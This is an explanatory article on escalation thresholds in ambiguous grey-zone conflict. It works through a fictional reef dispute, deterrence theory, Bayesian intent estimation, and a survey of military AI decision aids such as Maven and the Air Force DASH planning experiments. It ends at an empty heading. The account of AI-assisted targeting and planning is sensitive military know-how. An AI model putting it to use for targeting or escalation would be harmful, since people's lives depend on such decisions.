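# AI Decision Aids and Escalation Thresholds in Ambiguous Conflict

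## What is an escalation threshold, and what makes a conflict ambiguous?

An escalation threshold is a point in a conflict beyond which the parties expect the kind or scale of response to change. The first shot, the first foreign soldier across a border and the first use of a nuclear weapon are usually thresholds. Much rivalry between states stays below such points, in the grey zone between ordinary peacetime competition and open armed conflict. There, one side pressures another through acts that fall short of attack and whose purpose is hard to read. Military staffs who deal with these acts now use AI decision aids, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. Most of the ideas needed to judge such software come from Cold War writing on deterrence, the practice of discouraging an act by threatening consequences.

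Suppose two countries, Verrin and Osk, both claim a reef. Osk keeps a lighthouse crew there and has promised to defend the reef against attack. Verrin's coast guard has always stayed twelve nautical miles off. In January one of its cutters comes in to eleven miles and leaves the next day. In February two cutters come in to ten miles and stay a week. By June a group of unmarked fishing boats has anchored at four miles, and one of them has scraped an Osk supply boat in fog. Verrin's foreign ministry blames a drunken skipper. In October a mooring buoy appears inside the reef. Nobody has attacked anything, but Osk can no longer supply its lighthouse without steering through Verrin's boats.

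### Where thresholds come from

If a twelve-mile line at sea works as an escalation threshold, it does so because both coast guards noticed it, kept to it, and came to expect trouble beyond it, not because of anything in the water. The economist Thomas Schelling put such expectations at the centre of deterrence in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. American promises to defend other countries worked through what Soviet leaders expected, which neither government fully controlled.

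Enemies who cannot or will not negotiate can still keep to a limit if both pick out the same one. The limit therefore has to be conspicuous, such as a river, a border, or the difference between using a type of weapon and not using it. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog excerpt from a later chapter of Schelling's book, covers the standard example, the Korean War. American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, and nobody used nuclear weapons. "Only a few bombs across the river" would also have been a limit, but it is hard to see how two enemies could have settled on the same number.

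Game theorists call a point like this, where expectations naturally converge, a focal point. In an American Economic Association article, the economist Robert Sugden suggests that one may explain why the United States did not act when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, and why the Soviets retreated over Cuba in 1962, because each superpower tacitly conceded the other its own sphere of influence. This is conjecture, and both episodes have other explanations. The war in Ukraine is a messier example. According to *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine*, some limited and flexible ground rules developed piecemeal around the war, alongside ordinary nuclear deterrence, because the major powers had no formal means of regulating a clash between them.

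The best-known model of how thresholds fit together is the strategist Herman Kahn's ladder, from *On Escalation* (1965). It has 44 rungs, more than half of which involve some use of nuclear weapons. Most of the reef story would fit on a few rungs near the bottom. *Back to the Brink*, from HCSS, a strategic studies centre in The Hague, keeps the idea that each rung marks a new threshold but adds horizontal escalation, in which a conflict spreads to a new place or domain without becoming more intense. The ladder is also misleading because it implies an agreed order, when the parties may rank the steps differently. They may disagree, for example, about whether ramming a ship is worse than jamming its navigation. The ladder also implies that each step up is deliberate, but governments do slide into escalation that they never chose.

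### Location, clarity and response

Three things about a threshold can vary separately: where it lies, how clearly both sides know where it lies, and how reliably a response follows when someone crosses it.

In the autumn of 1950, United Nations forces drove the North Korean army out of the South and continued into North Korea. Washington considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, but it did. Later work in Chinese records suggests that Beijing's threshold was the 38th parallel, the old dividing line, rather than the approach to the Yalu much further north, as historians had long assumed. Beijing had signalled its intention too subtly for Washington to grasp. In the Syrian case of 2012 and 2013, by contrast, President Obama publicly called the use of chemical weapons a red line, and everyone knew roughly where it was, but the United States did not strike when the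 Syrian government crossed it. Gould-Davies uses the case to argue that red lines are almost never fixed features of a state's policy, since what governments say and even believe they will not accept can change quickly.

Clarity often helps a defender, but governments sometimes blur a line on purpose. In the 1950s President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles announced that the United States might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, a small island held by the government on Taiwan, depending on whether it looked like the prelude to an attack on Taiwan itself. Russia has been vague about which Western acts would lead it to use nuclear weapons. Sinovets (2023), in *Fifty shades of red*, argues that this language spreads fear of nuclear war but still reduces escalation, because it deters. Such vagueness works at the top of the escalation scale, where it makes people stay well clear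 of a catastrophe. Osk's problem is at the bottom of the scale, where its promise to defend the reef "against attack" leaves Verrin free to do anything short of one.

A threshold may also be undecided. Governments often do not know how they would respond to an act until they face it, and Osk's cabinet may never have discussed buoys. If so, Verrin could not locate the threshold with any amount of intelligence about Osk, because Osk has not yet set one.

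### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

A government escalates deliberately when it knowingly crosses a threshold, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. Escalation is inadvertent when a government acts deliberately but does not expect the act to cross the other side's threshold. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles for one target simply because they suited the job, but Serb leaders saw their first use as a major escalation. Escalation is accidental when the act itself is unintended. On 24 August 1940, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities for months.

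In the 1980s, and in his 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*, the political scientist Barry Posen described how a conventional war in Europe could turn nuclear through inadvertent escalation. In such a war, NATO would have attacked Soviet air-defence radars and hunted Soviet missile submarines in the Arctic for ordinary military reasons. Moscow would have seen its early warning and its safest means of nuclear retaliation shrink at the same time. It might then have decided to use its nuclear weapons while it still could, although NATO had not meant to threaten them.

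The distinction matters because each kind of escalation needs a different remedy. Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but they don't help with someone who does not realise there is a choice to make. That person needs to learn what the other side cares about. Preventing accidents requires training, reliable equipment and strict rules on when crews may fire.

Real cases do not always fit one category. On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese patrol boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later *Maddox* and a second destroyer, *Turner Joy*, spent hours defending themselves against attackers that were not there. The United States responded with air strikes on North Vietnamese naval facilities, and Congress soon authorised the use of force. The strikes were deliberate escalation, because Washington ordered them on purpose and knew they were an escalation. But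 Washington was responding to an attack that never happened, and that mistake was as unintended as any bombing error. Leaders in Hanoi had reason to know that their boats had not attacked on 4 August, so the strikes would have looked to them like plain aggression.

It helps to classify each act separately rather than the episode as a whole. The crews' report was an error, and the strikes were deliberate escalation on a false premise. Checking the report might have prevented the strikes. It is not clear that more deterrence would have, because the Americans believed they were responding to an attack. If software produces the false report, the person who acts on it still escalates deliberately and will not experience the decision as an accident.

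The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* accepts that incidents can escalate a crisis but finds few conflicts in history that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a reason to distrust accounts in which a stray shot alone starts a war, but it is compatible with Posen's argument, in which governments authorise everything they do and misjudge how others will see it.

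### Small steps, sudden gains and probes

Verrin's conduct at the reef is salami slicing, which means gaining something large through a series of steps, each too small to provoke a strong response. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) defines it as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to expand while avoiding escalation. The name is usually traced to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who, according to *Salami Tactics*, claimed in the late 1940s to have beaten his rivals by getting them to cut ever larger pieces off their own party.

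Schelling thought that a child must have invented the method of advancing in steps too small to provoke a response. Told not to go in the water, the child sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, getting no wetter than before. The child starts wading, goes a little deeper, and before long the parents are shouting not to swim out of sight. The method works on governments because most commitments are ambiguous in detail. A commitment doesn't apply to violations below some threshold, and the threshold itself is unclear. *Credible Commitments*, a set of teaching notes on deterrence, gives the Cold War example of the Soviet Union sending "military advisors" to East Germany, which might or might not count as an invasion. Schelling added that the method can fail, as it did in Cuba, where the Soviet Union kept expanding its military presence until the United States reacted.

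A fait accompli is a gain taken outright, which leaves the other side to accept it or fight to reverse it. The buoy inside the reef is a small example. Briefing slides from NSI (2018), a research company, distinguish it from coercion, where the challenger makes a threat and the victim hands something over. In a fait accompli, the challenger doesn't need a credible threat to make the gain, though one helps in keeping it, and the approach is viable only while the aims are limited. It also changes the defender's task. Deterrence requires the opponent to do nothing, but once the buoy is in place, Osk has to make Verrin undo what it has done. As Schelling observed, that requires the defender to move first, set a deadline and say how far the opponent must pull back. Levy, in *Deterrence & Coercive Diplomacy*, makes the same distinction between dissuading an act and responding to one already taken.

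*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) describes a crisis as a contest between a challenger looking for things to take and a defender drawing red lines around them, whereas earlier scholars mainly described it as a contest in showing resolve. In Altman's phrase, challengers look for ways to "advance without attacking". Using data on every land grab since 1918, Altman found that states gained territory far more often by fait accompli than by coercing another state to cede it. Two-thirds of the grabs targeted a geographical grey area, either an island awkwardly located between two countries or a stretch of unclear border. This pattern fits the theory well, but states also quarrel over places with unclear ownership, so some of these grabs would have targeted grey areas even if the theory were wrong. *Dan Altman* (2026), the Dickey Center's notice of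 Altman's book *Taking Territory*, draws on 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. It reports that the fait accompli has become the main mode of conquest and that miscalculated ones have sparked many of the wars since 1945.

A challenger may also probe, taking a limited action mainly to learn how an opponent will respond. The cutter that came in to eleven miles and left the next day looks like an example. According to the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke, a limited probe suits a challenger who is unsure whether the defender is committed, because it is easy to call off. A challenger who believes there is no commitment can go straight to the fait accompli. George and Smoke (1974), in *The Berlin Deadline Crisis, 1958-1959*, describe an opening move that partly resembles a probe. On 10 November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said in a speech that the time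 had come for East Germany to control access to Berlin. For two weeks no NATO government responded publicly. On 27 November formal Soviet notes proposed turning West Berlin into a "free city" and allowed six months to reach agreement. It is impossible to tell from the dates whether the silence encouraged the Soviets to send the notes, since Moscow may already have had them ready. A probe can also be a sign of caution. The strategist Bernard Brodie, in *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, counts the Berlin moves of 1958 and 1961 as probes and takes them as signs that the Soviets were reluctant to push too hard.

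### Who, what and why

The reef is hard for Osk because Osk is unsure of several different things about what it is seeing.

Osk may not know who acted. The fishing boats carry no markings and could belong to Verrin's navy, to a militia Verrin pays, or to fishermen. Communist governments in the Cold War sent "volunteers" into foreign conflicts to create similar doubt about who was responsible. Even when Osk knows the boats are Verrin's, it may not know whether the government ordered the action or a captain acted on impulse.

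A government may not know what was done. If a supply boat has a scrape along its side, the cause could be a ramming or a clumsy turn, which leave similar marks, and fog can make it hard to see which happened. The Gulf of Tonkin was an extreme case, in which the crews were wrong about whether there had been any attack.

Osk may also not know why the other side is acting. It can have perfect video of two cutters at ten miles and still be unable to say whether they are there to survey, to impress voters at home, or to start a blockade. With better cameras, Osk could settle many questions about what happened and some about who did it, but it would still have to infer the purpose. Analysts do this through intent estimation, which means assigning probabilities to the possible purposes behind an opponent's acts. Some of the newer decision aids also attempt it.

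Schelling describes how challengers exploit this. They stop a convoy or fly over a border, and if anyone objects, they say that it was an accident or that nobody authorised it. If nobody objects, they carry on and do more. Their aims therefore depend on how others respond. In January, Verrin's government may have had no plan to take the reef, only a readiness to see how far it could get. In that case, what Verrin intends depends partly on what Osk does next.

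### Two opposite failures

A defender can respond too little or too much. Under-response means failing to act on a step that the defender had meant to resist, which moves the threshold in the opponent's favour. Schelling imagined the United States letting the Soviet Union take California and then fighting with full force over Texas. The Soviet leaders, he wrote, "could sue for breach of promise", because giving up California had practically told them that they could have Texas too. Over-response means using force or threats against an act that did not warrant them, often because someone misread it. Schelling's example was a few drunken soldiers wandering across a border, which no sensible government would start a war over.

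Simple arithmetic shows why it is hard to escape both. Let *p* be the probability that Osk's staff assign to a given approach being part of a campaign to take the reef. Osk loses *U* if it lets such an approach pass, and *O* if it uses force against an approach that is not part of a campaign. Ignoring any losses from a correct decision, Osk should resist when *p* × *U* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *O*, which means when *p* is above *O* / (*O* + *U*). Suppose firing on innocent fishermen is a loss of 9 and giving up a mile of water is a loss of 1. Osk should then hold its fire unless it is more than 90% sure. But if Osk counts the whole reef, twelve such miles, as the stake, *U* is 12 and the threshold drops to 9/21, or about 43%. Salami slicing keeps the defender repeating the first calculation for each of the twelve miles. The second calculation also has a weakness, because it assumes that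 letting one step pass loses the reef and that resisting once saves it.

If Osk lowers its threshold, it will resist more real encroachments but also more innocent approaches. Raising it does the reverse. With the same evidence, moving the threshold can't reduce both errors. Better evidence can, which is the main hope behind decision aids. Osk can also choose milder responses, such as escorting its supply boats or publishing the video. These do less harm if mistaken, but Verrin also risks less by ignoring them.

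The opponent's reactions make it even harder to reduce one failure without increasing the other. Schelling suggested that a country which cannot honour every ambiguous commitment might gain from a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable, like an owner who sets a booby trap at random. That would discourage probes, but the country would have to accept some over-response as policy. Reassurance has the opposite drawback. If Osk works hard to show that it will never shoot by mistake, it may persuade Verrin that it will never shoot at all.

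Either failure can erode a threshold. If Osk leaves enough approaches unanswered, twelve miles no longer marks the point at which it would fight, and that point moves towards the lighthouse without either government announcing it. The line also loses its meaning if Osk shoots at a few lost fishermen outside it. As Schelling pointed out, a threat to shoot at the next step gives the other side a choice only if stopping prevents the shot. Once Verrin's captains expect to come under fire wherever they sail, they no longer have a reason to stay at twelve miles.

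## What do AI decision aids do for commanders, and which are in use?

AI decision aids can help commanders notice a possible threat, work out what it is doing and choose a response, though few products do all three. Osk's main data cable, for example, runs along the seabed a few miles south of the reef. One night a cargo ship slows down above it, switches off the transponder that broadcasts its name and position, and drifts back and forth over the same two miles for five hours. The ship may have engine trouble, or its crew may be about to drag an anchor through the cable. Osk's navy has to notice the ship, interpret its behavior and decide how to respond before it leaves.

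### From sensor to decision

The work starts with collecting data. The ship appears as a blip on coastal radar, a few pixels in a satellite image and a gap in the transponder records, which are often held in separate systems. Software matches them by time and position and draws a single track on a map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into one such system. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project behind it, said staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. People still choose which feeds to connect and where to point the sensors. If Osk has no radar covering that stretch of water, the map will look the same as if nothing were there.

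The software then uses anomaly detection to flag the ship as unusual. It learns from past traffic what ships normally do in an area and scores how far each new track departs from that. If 99 out of 100 ships cross the cable in under an hour, a five-hour stay gets a high score. But the score measures only how unusual the track is, so a ship with a dead engine may score as high as a saboteur. An officer sets the score that triggers an alert. With 200 ships a day, alerting on the highest-scoring 1% gives the watch two ships to check, and 5% gives it ten. Nordic Warden, a British-led system, scores ships near northern European cables in broadly this way.

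Working out why the ship is there is harder. One technique is a probabilistic model of the opponent's plans, which lists the ship's possible purposes and how likely each is to produce the behaviour observed. Suppose Osk's analysts believe that of every 100 ships loitering here, 90 have broken down, 8 are surveying the seabed and 2 mean to cut the cable, and that a crew switches off its transponder in 5% of breakdowns, 50% of surveys and 80% of sabotage attempts. Of those 100 ships, about 4.5 broken-down ships, 4 survey ships and 1.6 saboteurs would switch off their transponders. The silent transponder therefore raises the probability of sabotage from 2% to about 16%, but a breakdown is still the most likely explanation at 45%. More elaborate models treat a plan as a sequence of steps and update the probabilities as each step appears. COMPASS, a programme at the Pentagon's research agency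 DARPA, explored prompting an opponent to react and learning from the reaction. The arithmetic is easy, but people have to supply the inputs, and for rare events like sabotage those are mostly guesses.

Language models do a different part of this job. They can read port records, intercepted messages and old incident reports, and write a page about the ship. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible responses. His remark, which CSIS repeats, is unusually direct evidence that intent estimation is part of a working military system, but it doesn't show how often the interpretations are right. A language model can also write that sabotage is "likely" without having calculated a probability like the 16% above, so the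 analyst has to decide how much weight to give that word.

Osk's staff now need courses of action, or proposed plans of response. They could call the ship by radio, send an aircraft to photograph it, put a cutter beside it or board it. Planning software works out plans from the available units and the limits on fuel, distance and time, and a language model can draft them in words. People set the objective and the rules, such as a ban on boarding outside Osk's waters.

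Simple software might rank the plans by how soon each unit could arrive. Game-theoretic planning also accounts for the opponent's choices. Suppose Verrin responds by sending warships with probability *q*. Osk's staff value boarding at 10 if no warships come and −20 if they do, and keeping a cutter alongside at 6 if no warships come and −2 if they do. The average value is then 10 − 30*q* for boarding and 6 − 8*q* for the cutter, so boarding ranks first only if *q* is below about 18%. A fuller version also assigns payoffs to Verrin and works out which response it would prefer, but somebody in Osk then has to guess those payoffs too.

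In the last step, the commander approves one of the proposed plans, changes it or rejects them all. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley's official account of an American experiment, Colonel John Ohlund compares the software to a staff officer who packages the options for a general. By the time the general sees those options, though, other people have already chosen the sensors, the alert level and the value assigned to each outcome.

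### What the American military has fielded

The Maven Smart System has the clearest record of use. Project Maven began in 2017 with the narrow task of picking out objects in drone video that analysts were watching for sixteen hours a day. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. For strikes, the present system puts most of the steps from detection to attack on one screen. A computer-vision model draws a yellow box around a possible target, an analyst checks the label, and the software ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit it. The operator can then order the strike and watch the result. According to CSIS, about 20 people using Maven in exercises by an American army corps in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000. CSIS relies heavily on Palantir's documents and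 demonstrations, so its account is more reliable on what Maven does than on how well it works.

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Much of that growth came with the war against Iran, which began in February. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets, but the statement gives no error rate.

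According to the same testimony, US European Command has made Maven its main command-and-control display, replacing an older shared map of forces. This matters for the grey zone because European Command was supporting Ukraine rather than fighting a war of its own, so its staff are likely to view ambiguous peacetime events on this display. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every American regional command already used the system. *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported that Poland signed a contract for Maven in November, which does not mean that its forces are using it yet.

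Maven has used Anthropic's Claude as its language model. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in response the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from their military products. At the time of CSIS's writing in spring 2026, it was unclear which model would replace Claude. Two models may summarise the same incident differently, so test results for one are weak evidence of how its replacement will perform.

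GenAI.mil has far more users but a more limited role. The Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, announced it in December 2025 as a portal to commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini (*The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). By the end of August 2026, the department counted over 1.7 million users among its roughly 3 million personnel. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) cites an official who said about that many used it nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure from another official.

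The Department of War says the ChatGPT version is for unclassified paperwork, including planning and policy. It is therefore poorly suited to assessing a live incident, though an officer could use it to draft the background paper that everyone reads beforehand. Officials plan to offer similar models on the secret and top-secret networks, where the intelligence reports are kept.

### What is still on trial

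Thunderforge is a planning project for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract, with Microsoft supplying language models and the arms maker Anduril supplying its Lattice software (DefenseScoop, 2025). Defense One (2025) reported that the project's stated purposes were developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theatre, and strategic assessment. AI agents, programs that carry out several steps on their own, would play through wargames and refine proposed courses of action, according to MeriTalk. The Maritime Executive reported a more mundane view that the main gain may be in collating logistical data, which can take hundreds of hours.

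In June 2025 Indo-Pacific Command was about to use the tools in a tabletop exercise against a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). Scale AI later used the project to promise 36% faster planning in an advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. The figure comes from the seller and measures speed rather than the quality of the plans. Another tool was intended to give commanders new target options "within seconds", but this capability was unconfirmed when Tucker (2026) described it in June 2026 in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*.

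In the US Air Force's DASH experiments, software teams spend a week or two building planning tools. Battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons, then try the tools in a simulated fight. Officials told Breaking Defense that in the first experiment, in 2025, the tools doubled the number of problems battle managers could handle and tripled the number of valid solutions, with errors on a par with human ones.

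In the second experiment, software matched weapons to targets in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working alone and was about as accurate, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is some 300 per problem, far more than a commander could read, so the ranking method largely determines which one is chosen. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the machines wrote ten plans in about eight seconds while people wrote three in 16 minutes, but that not all of the machine plans would work. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and a tired officer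 could easily miss them.

In the third experiment, the best tool's plans were 97% "viable and tactically valid", against 48% for people's plans, according to Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People took about 19 minutes and the software took less than one. These figures compare the best of several tools with ordinary human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under time pressure, and that the winning company had reformatted all of the briefing data for its software. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operations, and writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a unit could carry out. The result is good evidence that software can plan faster than a stressed crew in an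 unfamiliar scenario, but much weaker evidence about how it would compare with an experienced staff in a familiar one.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools. The first recommended what to do about a target, the second ranked the means of doing it, and the third added supporting forces. One captain's team completed five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the data was still being analysed, and that the first tool identified and categorised whatever the sensors had found. Neither official account mentions estimating why something is there, which is the step Osk needs most. An experiment in July came closer to Osk's problem. Ohlund said in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that it focused on game theory and on "complex, ambiguous problems" with no perfect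 answer, but the account gives no results.

### Chinese decision aids

There is less public evidence about China. Two experts interviewed for Desmarais's *AI on the battlefield* said no public information suggested that China had integrated AI into its military in any way. One of them, Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations, added that Chinese leaders were very concerned about keeping the technology under control.

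Chinese military researchers have worked on decision aids. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Meta's freely available Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for handling intelligence and supporting operational decisions. This was research, and it does not prove that any Chinese headquarters uses such a tool. But the lack of confirmed use is only weak evidence that none does, because the Pentagon publicises its systems to win money from Congress and the Chinese military has no similar reason to publicise its own.

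### Open war and peacetime incidents

Most of the evidence concerns finding and striking targets, which is a different problem from interpreting a ship's presence over an undersea cable. In open war the main question is often what an object is, and somebody can in principle check the answer. A wrong answer can be disastrous, as in the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the building had once been a naval facility. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note, but the analyst's software had no link to the official target database. Connecting the two might have prevented the strike.

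No database records the cargo ship's purpose, and a sharper image would not reveal it, just as good video could not show the purpose of the cutters at the reef. Designers can train a targeting aid on thousands of labelled pictures of trucks and launchers, but there are few confirmed cases of cable sabotage, and governments still argue about the purpose behind some of them.

The range of responses differs too. In war, a commander has usually already decided to use force, so it makes sense to rank options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Osk hasn't decided that anyone is an enemy. Its best option may be a radio call, or a telephone call to Verrin's coast guard, and a tool that only matches weapons to targets cannot propose either. A good ranking would also have to include how Verrin will interpret each option.

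Feedback is also worse in peacetime. After a strike, a drone can usually show whether the missile hit what the operator chose. But if the cargo ship switches its transponder back on at dawn and sails away, Osk may never learn whether the crew had been repairing an engine or had lost their nerve, so the navy cannot record whether the software's alert was right.

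## Can software infer an opponent's intent from ambiguous acts?

Software can estimate an opponent's intent, but ambiguous acts provide little evidence of it, so the estimate depends heavily on what people assumed beforehand. The usual method is Bayesian updating, as in the calculation about the ship over Osk's cable. It begins with a prior, the probability an analyst assigns to a hostile purpose before seeing new evidence. The analyst then estimates how likely that evidence would be if the purpose were hostile, and how likely if it were harmless. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Combining the prior with this ratio gives the posterior, the probability of a hostile purpose given the evidence.

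### Base rates

Suppose Verrin's navy often exercises near the reef, and 1% of its exercises hide preparations for an attack. Osk buys an aid that flags 90% of those exercises and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 exercises, 100 would hide preparations, and the aid would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 495 of the 9,900 harmless exercises. Only 90 of the 585 flags would be right, so a flagged exercise would have about a 15% chance of hiding preparations for an attack.

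Osk's admiral needs the chance of an attack if there is a flag, whereas the 90% figure is the chance of a flag if there is an attack. The prior odds of an attack are 1 to 99, and the likelihood ratio is 90/5, or 18. Multiplying them gives odds of 18 to 99, which is 15% again. Catching every attack would raise this only to 17%. For an attack to be at least as likely as not after a flag, an aid that caught 90% of attacks would have to flag no more than about 0.9% of harmless exercises.

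The flag is still useful. If the aid doesn't raise one, the chance of a hidden attack falls from 1% to about 0.1%. A 15% chance of losing the reef might well justify calling crews back from leave, but it would be unlikely to justify opening fire.

### When more data changes nothing

If an act is equally likely under hostile and harmless intent, its likelihood ratio is 1, so the posterior equals the prior, even after a thousand such acts. If Verrin's cutters would spend a week at ten miles either to chart the seabed or to rehearse a blockade, even perfect video of them could not settle their purpose. Seeing a single tanker might help Osk more, because ships on a blockade need refuelling at sea and ships on a short survey do not. A run of such visits may also be informative if it changes over time, but detecting such a change is a separate problem.

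Robert Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, describes how the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway in 1940. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. The ships' course was consistent with that plan, but also with an invasion of Norway, which is what happened. Jervis did not think the interpretation foolish, but he thought officials should have been less confident until the two possible routes diverged.

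The best-known study of warning is the analyst Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor. As RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarizes it, she argued that the attack came as a surprise because Americans did not see the signals amid the noise. In Bayesian terms, a signal is evidence that is more likely under one explanation than another, and noise is everything else. The two can look alike when they arrive, so collecting twice as much information may just double both.

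*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) uses a Bayesian model to reconstruct the last ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. American stations last picked up radio signals from the Japanese carriers on 26 November 1941. In the model, a fleet has an 80% chance of being silent in any half-day, whether it is in home waters or in the open Pacific, so silence alone could not distinguish carriers in port from carriers on their way to Hawaii. The chance is 50% for a fleet near Manila, the expected target, so silence was evidence against the carriers being there. On 1 December, naval intelligence concluded that the carriers were still in home waters.

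The model never rated an attack on Hawaii as likely, and even on 6 December it put the probability for the coming week at only 2.5%. It still recommends an alert on 2 December, because Blum and Paté-Cornell set the loss from an alert at one hundred-thousandth of the loss from an unwarned attack. They estimated these losses themselves, since the wartime papers record none, and they built the example knowing where Japan had attacked, so it can't prove that a computer would have saved the fleet. The reasoning still holds, and it is the same weighing of losses that set Osk's threshold for resisting. Osk must also account for the risk that Verrin may take an alert for preparation to attack. That risk hardly mattered in 1941, when Washington already thought war inevitable.

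### One source, three reports

Updating also goes wrong when several reports come from one source and the analyst treats them as independent. Say Osk's staff put the chance that Verrin is planning a landing at 5%. An intelligence cable, a newspaper and a note from an ally then all report that Verrin is loading building materials. If each report is four times as likely when Verrin is planning a landing as when it isn't, one report raises the probability to 17%, and three independent reports raise it to 77%. But if all three came from the same dock worker, the probability should still be 17%.

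Blum and Paté-Cornell's model handles this by treating dependent sources as a single source and reassessing the reliability of its old reports whenever a new one arrives, which requires careful records. When a language model summarises hundreds of documents, the same claim will often appear in different words without its origin, and the model may treat the repetition as confirmation. Software that tracked the origin of every report could do better than a tired analyst, but agencies would have to tell each other who their sources are, which they are often unwilling to do.

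### Two officers, one flag

Jervis argued that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when it is ambiguous. In an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, people took longer to recognise playing cards in the wrong colours, such as red spades, and sometimes mistook them at first for normal cards. Jervis did not regard this habit as simply irrational. Churchill fitted each ambiguous Nazi move to his own beliefs much as Chamberlain did, but Churchill started from better beliefs.

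Bayesian updating has the same property. After a flag with a likelihood ratio of 18, an officer who began at 1% should move to 15%, while a colleague who began at 50% should move to 95%. Both are reasoning correctly, so the aid can't settle their disagreement. If it displays a single probability, somebody has already chosen a prior for them. Jervis also thought that states tend to see others as more hostile, centralised and coordinated than they are. If Osk's analysts build those tendencies into the software, it will show an act caused by one captain's bad temper as a step in Verrin's plan.

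### Why intent is harder than detection

One difficulty, as with cable sabotage, is the shortage of past cases. HCSS's *Catching the Trigger* built a model of conflict between states from 9,736 cases, half of them peace and half conflict. Only 830 were the beginning of a conflict. An even mix makes it easier to train a model, but the model's probabilities then don't reflect how often conflict really occurs. If such a model gives a 90% probability of conflict, and conflict really occurs in 1% of cases, the same evidence supports only about 8%. Developers can correct for this when they know the true rate, but nobody knows how often buoys lead to landings.

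The opponent may also be undecided, as Verrin's government may have been in January. Jervis understood a state's intention as how it feels it will act in a wide range of future contingencies, and added that leaders may not know how they would act. If Verrin is undecided, "a 30% chance that Verrin intends to take the reef" puts a number on a plan that does not exist. It would be more useful to estimate how likely Verrin is to come closer if Osk does nothing, and how likely if Osk sends an escort.

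Verrin may also try to deceive the software. Osk's engineers measured the 90% and the 5% on Verrin's past behaviour, and Verrin can behave differently in future. If it learned what triggers a flag and hid those signs well enough to cut the catch rate to 30%, the chance of attack after a flag would be less than 6%. It could also stage the same signs in harmless exercises until Osk stopped reacting. Even honest sources can mislead. According to Jervis, Germany and Japan sometimes misinformed their own ambassadors, so a perfect transcript of what those ambassadors believed would have misled its readers.

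Finally, a model's makers may assume that the opponent reasons as they do. A programmer in Osk who has to guess Verrin's payoffs will tend to enter what a sensible government in Osk would want. Jervis observed that it is hard to notice when the other side is playing an entirely different game. A language model's training data includes a great deal about foreign governments, but much less of what their cabinets say in private. The models that forecast each other's moves in the strategist Kenneth Payne's crisis games had an easier task, because their opponents were built much like themselves.

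### Forecasting outbreaks of violence

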